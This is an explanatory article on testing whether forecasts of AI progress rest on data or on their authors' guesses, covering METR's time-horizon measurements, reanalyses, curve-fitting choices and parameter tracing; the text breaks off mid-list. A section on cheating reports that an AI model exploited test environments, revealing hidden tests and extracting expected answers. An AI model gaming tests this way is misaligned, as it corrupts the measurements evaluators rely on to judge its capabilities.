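# How to test whether a forecasting model of AI progress follows the data or its authors' assumptions

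## What AI forecasting models contain, and what it means to validate one

A forecasting model of AI progress calculates a date for some future capability from present-day measurements and its authors' assumptions. The capability is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, or a narrower milestone on the way there. One such milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace all of an AI developer's human coders. Researchers, companies and officials use these dates to plan.

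A model may give 2030 because a measured trend leads there, or because its authors picked a number that leads there under almost any trend. The curves, equations and probability ranges usually published with a date don't show how much it depends on the data. To find out, a reader can check whether different data would have changed the date, and by how much.

### A model small enough to work by hand

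A forecasting model contains three kinds of numbers. Measured inputs describe the present, such as how well current systems do on a test. Fitted parameters are properties of a curve drawn through a series of measurements, usually its slope. Guessed parameters are quantities that nobody has measured, so the authors supply them from judgement, sometimes helped by a survey or an analogy.

The smallest useful model has one of each. It rests on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If the horizon now is H and it doubles at a steady pace, then after n doublings it is H × 2ⁿ. The milestone arrives when this reaches the horizon that the milestone requires. Solving for n gives the number of doublings still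 to come, and multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait:

time to milestone = log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND, reports that at the end of 2025 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours and the doubling time over 2019–2025 at about seven months. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is about 400 times as long, which takes 8.6 doublings, or about 60 months. Counting from December 2025, the model predicts an automated coder at the end of 2030.

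Each of the three numbers affects that date differently. If METR's estimate of the current horizon were twice the true value, the milestone would come one doubling, or seven months, later. A doubling time of four months instead of seven would bring it forward by more than two years. Changing only the threshold, without disputing any measurement, moves the date by four years, from late 2028 for one work-month (167 hours) to the end of 2032 for ten work-years. Both thresholds can be defended, since a month-long project already exercises most of what a programmer does, while a codebase that a team has built over years may demand much more.

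The third number is always a judgement. No automated coder exists, so nobody can measure its horizon, and the work of a coding staff is not a single task with a known length. Someone has to choose a task length to represent the whole job. More test results will make the first two numbers more precise, but not this one.

### Six models and what their authors supply

Published models build on this calculation in two ways. Some replace the time horizon with another measured series, most often computing power ("compute"). These are trend extrapolations, which fit a curve to a measured series and extend it. Others, called structural models, replace the steady doubling time with equations for how causes such as compute, labour and automation produce progress. Structural models often measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Many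 also include an R&D uplift, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it.

Six models matter most here. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each wrote one for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. METR made one by extrapolating its own measurements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, built GATE. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch made the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later replaced that model with a new one.

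| Model | What it extrapolates | What its authors supply |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra, 2020) | Affordable training compute, adjusted for better algorithms | The compute that AGI needs, anchored on the human brain; future willingness to spend |
| Takeoff model (Davidson, 2023) | Effective compute, with AI speeding up AI research | The compute that AGI needs; the gap between partial and full automation of research |
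| METR's trend (March 2025) | Time horizon against calendar time | The task length that matters; the belief that the trend will hold |
| GATE (Epoch AI, 2025) | Compute and software progress, tied to a model of the economy | The compute that full automation needs; how automation spreads across tasks |
| AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025) | Time horizon, with doublings that can speed up | The horizon a superhuman coder needs; how fast doublings shorten; the R&D uplift |
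| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Time horizon against effective compute | The horizon an automated coder needs; several parameters of research automation |

In the compute-based models, the brain's computing capacity has the same role as the required horizon in the small model. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of this capacity differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what one measures and how, and that modest changes to the biological estimates can move Cotra's dates by decades. The step from "as much compute as a brain" to "as capable as a person" is also an assumption. Davidson's equations include a feedback that Cotra's leave out, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. This added more uncertain parameters, which now dominate the output, according to the RAND review. Making a model's structure more realistic can therefore make the model depend more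 on judgement.

These models still respond to data. Compute and algorithms advanced faster after 2020 than the models' authors had expected, and Sarma and colleagues cite a rerun with updated trends that moved the central date from 2040 to around 2030. A forecast can therefore depend heavily on a guess and still shift by ten years when the measurements change. Every model on the list both uses data and contains guesses, so a reader learns almost nothing about a model from being told that it does either.

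### Calibration and validation

Modellers calibrate a model by setting its parameters so that it reproduces known data. An in-sample fit is agreement with the data used to calibrate the model, while an out-of-sample fit is agreement with data not used in calibration. An in-sample fit is much easier to achieve, because a curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass close to almost any short series of data.

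Validation means testing a model for a stated purpose against evidence not used to build it. The definition includes a purpose because a model may predict next year's time horizon well enough for a laboratory to plan its next round of tests, but be useless for predicting when the automated coder will arrive.

Earth scientists argued over the words "verified" and "validated" a generation before AI forecasters needed them. Regulators wanted assurance that they could rely on computer models of groundwater for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste, and modellers had begun to describe their models in these terms. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, objected that nobody can establish the truth of such a model. One can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics,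 where every component is known and nothing from outside can interfere. A model of an aquifer is open because its makers know the properties of the rock at only a few places, average over detail too fine to represent, and use measurements that themselves depend on assumptions about how the instruments work.

Openness makes a test result hard to interpret, whether the prediction fails or succeeds. If it fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in any of the supporting assumptions, and often no simple test shows which. If it succeeds, other models might have produced the same output, with no way to tell from the available data which is right. Oreskes and colleagues call this nonuniqueness. Two errors can also cancel out, making a faulty model look correct.

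The small model shows how easily this happens. If the current horizon is still five hours and the next doubling still takes seven months, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it, the curve is superexponential, meaning that it grows faster than any exponential. After three doublings, a little under two years, it is only two months ahead of the steady trend, a gap that the scatter between individual AI systems could hide. But it reaches a horizon of one work-year almost 19 months before the steady trend does. A forecaster with a short record could fit either curve to it, and would then have to choose between them based on an argument about how AI progress works.

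Cancelling errors are a particular danger in structural models. Suppose a model overstates both how much AI tools already speed up research and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The first error makes past progress look too fast and the second makes it look too slow, so together they may reproduce the historical record. A good fit to past data would then hide both errors, which would stop cancelling once AI does most of the research and the speedup term grows large.

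The obvious remedy is to hold some data back. Hydrologists did this by tuning a model on the first part of a record and checking it against the second. Oreskes and colleagues observed that the check usually failed at first, and that modellers then adjusted the parameters until the second part fitted too, which made it more calibration data. They called the result "forced empirical adequacy" and thought it should worry anyone who uses such a model to argue that a waste site will stay safe for a very long time. A small input error may have no detectable effect over the recorded years but grow large over a longer period, and conditions may change in ways the record never contained. AI forecasters face both problems. The second is more severe for them than for most forecasters, because several of their models predict that AI will transform the process that generated the data.

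Confirmation remains possible, and it comes in degrees. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction came true is a fallacy (affirming the consequent), but each success means the model has not been ruled out by that test, and successes of many different kinds support it better than repetitions of one. A structural model that correctly predicts training compute, time horizons and the R&D uplift has passed a harder test than one that predicts time horizons alone. Oreskes and colleagues would have dropped the word "validated" because it suggests a yes-or-no verdict and encourages modellers to claim a yes. They still recommend testing models, and their objection does not rule out "validation" in the limited sense defined above.

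### Testing before the milestone arrives

Waiting to see whether a model's forecast date was right takes too long to be a useful test. AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its arrival has resolved, and Sarma and colleagues list this among the basic limits on judging any AGI forecaster. A single arrival would also be weak evidence for choosing between models. If one model gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by 2030 and another gives a 50% chance by 2034, its arrival in 2031 would be unsurprising under both.

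A test therefore has to check a model's intermediate outputs, the quantities it predicts on the way to the milestone, such as next year's time horizon, the compute used in the largest training run, and how much AI speeds up research. The RAND review recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of who was accurate. It also warns that skill at short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

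In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts in economics, technology forecasting and AI forecasting what researchers should work on, then had them score one another's suggestions. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, by historical data or by near-term progress, scored highest for importance, at 4.62 out of 5. Only eight people scored it, so the rating shows little beyond what a small community cared about. The paper leaves open whether near-term progress can validate a longer forecast before that forecast resolves.

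Comparing a model's intermediate predictions with data tests only the parameters used to calculate those predictions. For example, two forecasters could use the same current horizon and doubling time in the small model, but set the requirement at a work-month and at ten work-years respectively. They would predict the same horizon for every future date, so no series of horizon measurements could favour one over the other, even though their predicted milestones are four years apart.

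Evidence on the required horizon has to come from elsewhere, mainly from observing what happens as systems reach each candidate threshold. If AI systems reach a horizon of one work-month and developers still need their programmers, the lower guess was wrong. The higher guess can't be tested until much later, unless full automation arrives before systems reach that horizon, which would show that the guess was too high. Accurate intermediate predictions are therefore evidence for the part of the model that produced them, and a reader needs to know which part that is before treating their accuracy as evidence for the final date.

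### How much outside testing has happened

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, complained that people debating AI and employment, or a runaway growth of machine intelligence, relied on theories of progress that they rarely set out in enough detail for anyone to evaluate the assumptions or extrapolate from them. The models in the table now come with stated assumptions, and the AI Futures Project put its model online, where visitors can replace the authors' parameter values with their own.

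Independent scrutiny has grown more slowly. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models, and outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test alternative assumptions. They single out Cotra's and Davidson's models as lacking systematic replication and adversarial testing. Critics have examined the central assumptions of biological anchors, but Sarma and colleagues find nothing like the competing research groups and repeated comparisons that climate modelling built up over decades. In their table of signals about AI timelines, they rate the robustness of compute trends as "high" and that of specific timeline predictions as "low", because the predictions lack a track record and are highly sensitive to the models' parameters.

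This finding should be treated with caution. Language models did the primary drafting of the RAND review, as its authors disclose, and the human team had to correct invented citations, misattributed quotations and overstated claims. The team then checked every reference, but anyone relying on a particular statement in the review should still read the work it cites. The authors also say that the review is not systematic, so it could have missed outside tests. It does cite a modest one, a rerun of older models with newer trends, which changed the inputs but not the equations. The narrower claim that no one had made outside testing a regular practice by early 2026 fits the rest of the review.

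## What the measured trends themselves assume

The small model above treats only the required horizon as a judgement, but the current horizon and doubling time it takes from METR's measurements also depend on judgements. METR had to decide which tasks to set, how to score them, which AI systems to include on its chart and what line to fit to the results. Different decisions would have given a different doubling time. Before comparing a model with "the trend", a forecaster needs to know how much the trend could change under other reasonable decisions.

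### From test results to a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page updated with new results, describes the method. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where no reliable human time exists, METR uses an estimate. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

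Next METR fits a curve to each system's results. Systems fail more often on longer tasks, and METR assumes that the success rate falls along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 1 and 0:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

A system succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.6, a system with a ten-hour horizon passes 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. A program searches for the h and β that make the system's passes and failures most likely.

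Finally, METR plots the h of each record-setting system against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line to the points. A straight line on that scale represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Each point is itself an estimate from a fitted curve, so it is affected by any errors in the task lengths.

Those lengths are rough. METR thinks its contractors take longer than an expert who does such work every day, because they come to a task without its background. Leaving out failed attempts, however, biases the lengths downward. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an essay by someone who wrote a task for METR's main collection, points out that testers could drop a task that was going badly and that METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, so slow workers often had no completion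 time to include in the average. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the testers as a very small and biased sample. Even without bias, the lengths would be noisy. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

The long tasks are the weakest part of the measurements. METR's (2026) January suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. No task runs longer than 30 hours. When task lengths are noisy, the tasks listed as longest tend to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems and hardly affects the others.

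### How reanalysis moves the newest points

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its program had scored each curve by how well it fit the data, minus a penalty that grew with the slope, β. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to discourage extreme values, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. When a system passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty lengthened the horizons of strong systems, while it shortened those of weak ones. The fix cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

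A 20% cut in the horizon is a third of a doubling, which moves a forecast date by about six weeks if the horizon doubles every 131 days. METR's follow-up analysis found larger effects. It focused on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon.

| How METR analysed Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass | about 9 h |
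| Adjusting for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd, because a better record produces a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person a few minutes. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so it has to flatten to fit them, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The effect of the public tasks comes almost entirely from the five that METR took from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three of them, while its predecessor had passed no attempts at one, a quarter at another and half at the third. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's analyst suspected that a handful of problems had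 simply moved the result.

Most of these alternatives give horizons within METR's confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. They would still flatten the trend line, because they shorten the newest horizons most. Shortening every horizon by the same percentage would not change the doubling time.

Changing the tasks has a comparable effect. In January METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time for systems released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

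A few tasks can also determine a single point on the trend. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours. Its official horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours and those failures pulled the fitted logistic curve down. The essay criticizes the use of only 14 samples in the decisive range.

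### What kind of work the tasks represent

Automatic scoring requires tasks with checkable answers, and much of a programmer's work has none. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

METR's next suite, in November 2026, partly addressed this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and the METR researchers who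 scored them considered none useful. In another, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared METR-based forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Inside OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Companies choose what they publish, and four months is a short record. But a model of when AI will replace a coding staff needs the trend for that staff's work, and Naam's comparison suggests that METR's trend may be a poor substitute.

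### When a system cheats

Scoring can change a horizon more than any choice of curve. In June 2026 METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the January suite and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

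METR normally marks a cheated attempt as a failure, and doing so gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as passes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then had no attempts left. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

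This affects whether a forecaster places a one-work-month horizon (167 hours) in the future or the past. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, an estimate of 11.3 hours in June 2026 leads to 167 hours in November 2027, and an estimate of 71 hours leads there in December 2026. A system at 270 hours has already passed it. Neither counting cheated attempts as passes nor counting them as failures is clearly right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the work.

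METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was sensible, but because METR used the trend to interpret its measurement, the measurement is not independent evidence for the trend.

Faulty tasks distort a series in ways that are harder to notice. METR's January revision removed or changed 68 of its original 170 tasks (40%), usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error or the task was easy to cheat on. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems approach the maximum score. They also found that researchers have documented contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, across widely used tests. Contamination makes progress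 look too fast, while saturation and scoring programs that reject correct answers make it look too slow. A benchmark with all three faults can still produce a smooth curve, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the benchmark is good.

By February 2026, the January suite was "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

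### The thin record on R&D uplift

Structural models need a second measured series, R&D uplift, which tracks how much AI already speeds up its own development. The evidence for it is much weaker than for time horizons, and almost all of it comes through the companies whose progress is being measured.

Experiments would be the best source. In METR's study of early 2025, experienced open-source developers did tasks with and without AI, and the tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals ranged from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown. By then the sample had a serious flaw, because the developers and tasks that had dropped out may have been the ones AI would have sped up most. METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers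 up, but cannot say by how much.

Surveys give larger numbers. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of the gap between developers' perceived and actual speed. When Anthropic cited a survey of its staff in a risk report, METR (2026) judged the survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

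Researchers can also infer the uplift from output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, did this from Anthropic's figures for how much code its staff produce, using an assumed model of how coding combines with other work; some of his colleagues disagree with the result. Any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed model. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding can only double code output. If they can replace some of their thinking by trying more things in code, code output can grow much further for the same gain in research.

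METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and its findings that November are the closest look so far. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. On the simplest reading, progress without the additional AI help would have been 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period, which implies an uplift of about 1.7 relative to that period. In informal Slack polls, staff had put their own speedup as high as 12 times.

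Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The figure also depends on choices like those behind the time horizon. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the pace in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. The choice of systems also matters, since adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace.

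### Choosing the window

Even if every point on METR's chart were exact, a forecaster would still have to decide how many to use. In METR's January figures, the doubling time is 89 days for systems released since 2024, 131 days for those released since 2023, and 196 days for those released since 2019. The last figure combines results from two task suites because METR did not retest the oldest systems on the new one.

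The table shows the effect of this choice by extending each trend line from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The model's horizon was 320 minutes on the January suite, a little more than the "nearly five hours" it had scored on the old one. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours, which is 31 times as long, would take almost exactly five doublings.

| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for late June 2026 | Reaches a 40-hour week | Reaches a 167-hour month |
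|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 h | 28 h | August 2026 | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 h | 17 h | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 h | 11 h | June 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of window shifts the forecast date for the work-month by 17 months. Across METR's confidence interval for the middle line, 107 to 161 days, the date shifts by only nine months, from May 2027 to February 2028. A forecaster who reports only the statistical uncertainty of one line therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

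One reason to use a short window is that the process behind the data has changed. Developers began training models heavily for long, multi-step work in 2024, and older systems may be a poor guide to how fast that training improves performance. But short stretches of any trend run fast or slow by chance, which favors a longer window. METR acknowledged in its original report that the new training might give a one-off boost, after which growth would slow. The 89-day figure also rests on the fewest systems, and METR gave no interval for it.

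The first results from later systems did not help to choose between the three lines. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 12 hours, above all three forecasts. That figure is from after the March fix, while the starting point of 320 minutes is from before it. If the fix cut both by the full 20%, the starting point should be 256 minutes, and Opus 4.6 beat the forecasts by even more. But METR's reanalyses without public tasks or with the noise adjustment give seven to eight hours, close to the two slower lines. GPT-5.6 Sol had two estimates in June: 11.3 hours, almost exactly on the slowest line, and 71 hours, far above the fastest. The interval for the lower estimate contained all three forecasts. The lines separate clearly only beyond about 16 hours, where the suite had stopped giving reliable values.

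The November suite includes longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in *The Information* that systems including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a work-week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months (110 days). The slowest January line would not have reached 40 hours until June 2027, so it now looks too slow. The new doubling time falls between those of the other two lines. If horizons kept doubling at that pace from November, they would reach a work-month around the middle of 2027. Because the tasks are new, this is a new estimate of the trend and only a loose test of the January lines.

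Newsroom America and Faisal both say METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's figure in March 2025 was seven months, for data since 2019. A reader who saw the new number in these reports would conclude that little had changed, although the pace had almost doubled relative to METR's original window.

### Choosing the curve

METR fits an exponential trend. For systems released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a logistic trend, in which growth slows towards a ceiling, because it has seen no slowing. Data from only the early part of a logistic curve could also barely determine the height of the ceiling.

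Many other curves remain possible. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, fitted two of them to METR's 11 data points for the 80% horizon. Both are superexponential, have three adjustable parameters, and fit the data almost equally well. In the first, the type used in the AI 2027 model, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.6 years and the horizon becomes infinite by 2030. In the second, which titotal calls "quadexp", growth speeds up gradually and the horizon in 2030 is a few months.

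To show how much such choices affect the forecast, titotal then drew six curves, each with a story under which it fits the data. The next table lists when each curve reaches the 80% horizon assumed to be required for a superhuman coder, which is 1.5 months for Jurkovic and ten years for Lifland.

| Curve | What a forecaster has to believe | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time; the earliest systems don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
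| AI 2027 superexponential | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI also speeds up research (Jurkovic's median values) | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| "New normal" exponential | The faster pace of 2024–2025 is permanent | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up gently, and all the data count | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| "Last gasp" logistic | Recent gains run out at a horizon of about ten hours | Never | Never |

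titotal endorsed none of the six and did not think them equally likely. Several discard inconvenient points, and the argument for discarding them often decides the date. The third and fifth curves are both exponentials and differ only in the window, yet they disagree by about four years on the lower threshold and six on the higher.

The predictions in the top two rows have since proved wrong. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026, and a horizon of one work-week was still news in November, so no system had come near 1.5 months by the middle of the year. This is evidence against those two curves with those parameter values, but the AI 2027 model itself gave a wide spread of dates around its median.

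### What penalties and held-out data can settle

Statisticians have two standard ways to choose between curves. One is to charge for complexity. Since an extra parameter never worsens the fit, the improvement has to be large enough to pay for it. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) set the price:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n the number of data points, and L the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted curve makes the observed data. The curve with the lower score is preferred. Suppose a forecaster has 11 points, with ordinary random scatter around the trend, and wants to add one parameter that lets an exponential bend. The extra parameter has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 17% under AIC and about 20% under BIC. With so few points, AIC favors extra parameters too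 readily, and its usual small-sample correction increases the required reduction to about 38%.

So a forecaster can use these criteria to check whether a short series contains evidence of any bend at all, but not to choose between titotal's two curves. Both curves have three parameters and receive the same penalty, so their scores differ only by the difference in fit, which is negligible. The scores also depend only on how the curves behave where there are data, while the forecasts differ about 2030.

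A good fit doesn't show that the series measures the right thing. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the running total with a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of AI. Each wave adds three parameters. They used AIC and other measures of fit, and reported that the sum did better than the other growth curves they tried. In their fitted curve, the current wave progresses fastest around 2024 and declines in 2035–2040 unless a new breakthrough arrives. METR's horizons, however, doubled faster after 2024 than before. A forecaster would draw opposite conclusions from these two results, although they don't strictly conflict, because the number of notable systems could level off while each new one is much more capable than the last.

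The other way is to hold some data back, as the hydrologists did, and see which curve predicts it best. METR did this for its logistic curves, leaving out one family of related tasks at a time. A version with a single slope for all AI systems predicted the missing results better than the standard version, which fits a separate slope for each system. The test could distinguish the two versions because METR has about 80 families of tasks and several attempts at each task.

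The trend through the systems has about a dozen points, and only the latest are useful for testing a forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Projecting nine months ahead from there gives about 145 minutes at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, and about 355 at the 3.5 months it had measured for 2024–2025. Opus 4.5 then scored 320 minutes on the January suite, closer to the faster forecast, and its interval of 170 to 729 excludes the slower one. On the old suite, the forecasts are about 135 and 335 minutes and the score is 289, but the interval of 110 to 1,268 contains both forecasts, so whether this held-out point could reject the long-run trend depended on METR's choice of tasks.

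titotal's pair needs more patience. If quadexp is what its name suggests, an exponential whose exponent is quadratic in time, then a year after the starting point in 2025 the two curves give 80% horizons of about 66 and 46 minutes. Opus 4.6's value of about 70 minutes is nearer the first, but METR's alternative analyses could double it, and so it rules out neither. After two years the curves give about 15 hours and four hours, a gap that good measurements on long tasks could detect.

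In structural models, neither criterion penalizes parameters that the modelers set by hand instead of fitting, however much those parameters bend the curve. titotal counted nine parameters in the full AI 2027 time-horizon method, most of them set by hand. If all nine were fitted to the 11 points, along with one more parameter for the scatter, the small-sample correction to AIC would divide by zero.

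## Tracing each parameter to data or to judgement

titotal's count of nine parameters shows how much freedom the AI 2027 modellers had, but not how they used it. A number typed in by hand may still come from a measurement, while a carefully fitted number may never enter the final calculation. To find out how much data gets into a forecast, a reader has to trace each parameter to its origin.

### Taking the inventory

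The first step is to list every number that affects the forecast date. The write-up usually has a table of parameters, but the code is a better source because it produces the date. Some inputs are easy to overlook, such as the ceiling of a curve or the day on which a simulation starts. The AI 2027 code had only about 300 lines, but titotal still found a rule in it that slows progress after 2029 and a start date that seemed to come from the computer's clock. Running the same code a day later might therefore give a different answer.

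The next step is to find the line of code that sets each parameter and trace the value back to its source. Most values can be labelled "measured", "fitted" or "guessed", with a fourth label, "survey", for those that come from asking people other than the authors. A survey value is still a judgement, but the survey also shows how much the respondents disagree.

The last step is to compare the code with the write-up. The values should match, every analysis in the write-up should feed into the simulation, and the code should be able to reproduce every published graph. A reader can test whether an analysis matters by deleting its data and rerunning the model. If the forecast stays the same, the analysis is not part of the model, even if it influenced the authors' thinking.

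*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes two methods behind the AI 2027 model. Both predict when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer does, 30 times faster and far more cheaply. The simpler method extends METR's trend until the 80% time horizon is long enough. The table lists its main inputs, with 80% intervals in brackets.

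| Parameter | Value | Origin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Measured |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | The authors' blend of trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months | Fitted, then adjusted |
| Required horizon | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years); Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 work-years) | Each author's estimate | Guessed |
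| Chance that doublings speed up | Lifland: 45%; Jurkovic: 40% | A recent speedup, and an argument about long tasks | Guessed |
| How much faster each doubling gets, if they do | 10% | None given | Guessed |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Past price falls, cut by about half | Fitted, then adjusted |

The current horizon is the only parameter taken directly from a measurement. The simulation set it to exactly 15 minutes, although METR's chart shows clear error bars around it, as titotal points out.

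Lifland's required horizon has the opposite problem. He thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, and raised this to ten years for METR's tasks. The interval around his ten-year estimate spans almost 14 doublings, which would take more than five years at 4.5 months each.

### Grading the sources with NUSAP

These labels are coarse. An estimate from price records and a number with no supporting evidence may both be labelled "guessed". Policy analysts have a more detailed system called NUSAP. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed that any number used in a policy decision should come with five pieces of information: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the range of error. The assessment is an overall verdict on the number, such as "optimistic". The pedigree describes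 how somebody arrived at the number, which can't be determined from its value or range of error.

Analysts score a pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. A version common in environmental modelling has four:

- **Proxy**: how closely the quantity measured matches the quantity the model needs, from no clear relation (0) to an exact measure (4).
- **Empirical basis**: from crude speculation (0) and educated guesses (1), through indirect or modelled data (2) and small samples of direct measurements (3), to controlled experiments and large samples (4).
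- **Method**: from no visible rigour (0) to the best practice of an established discipline (4).
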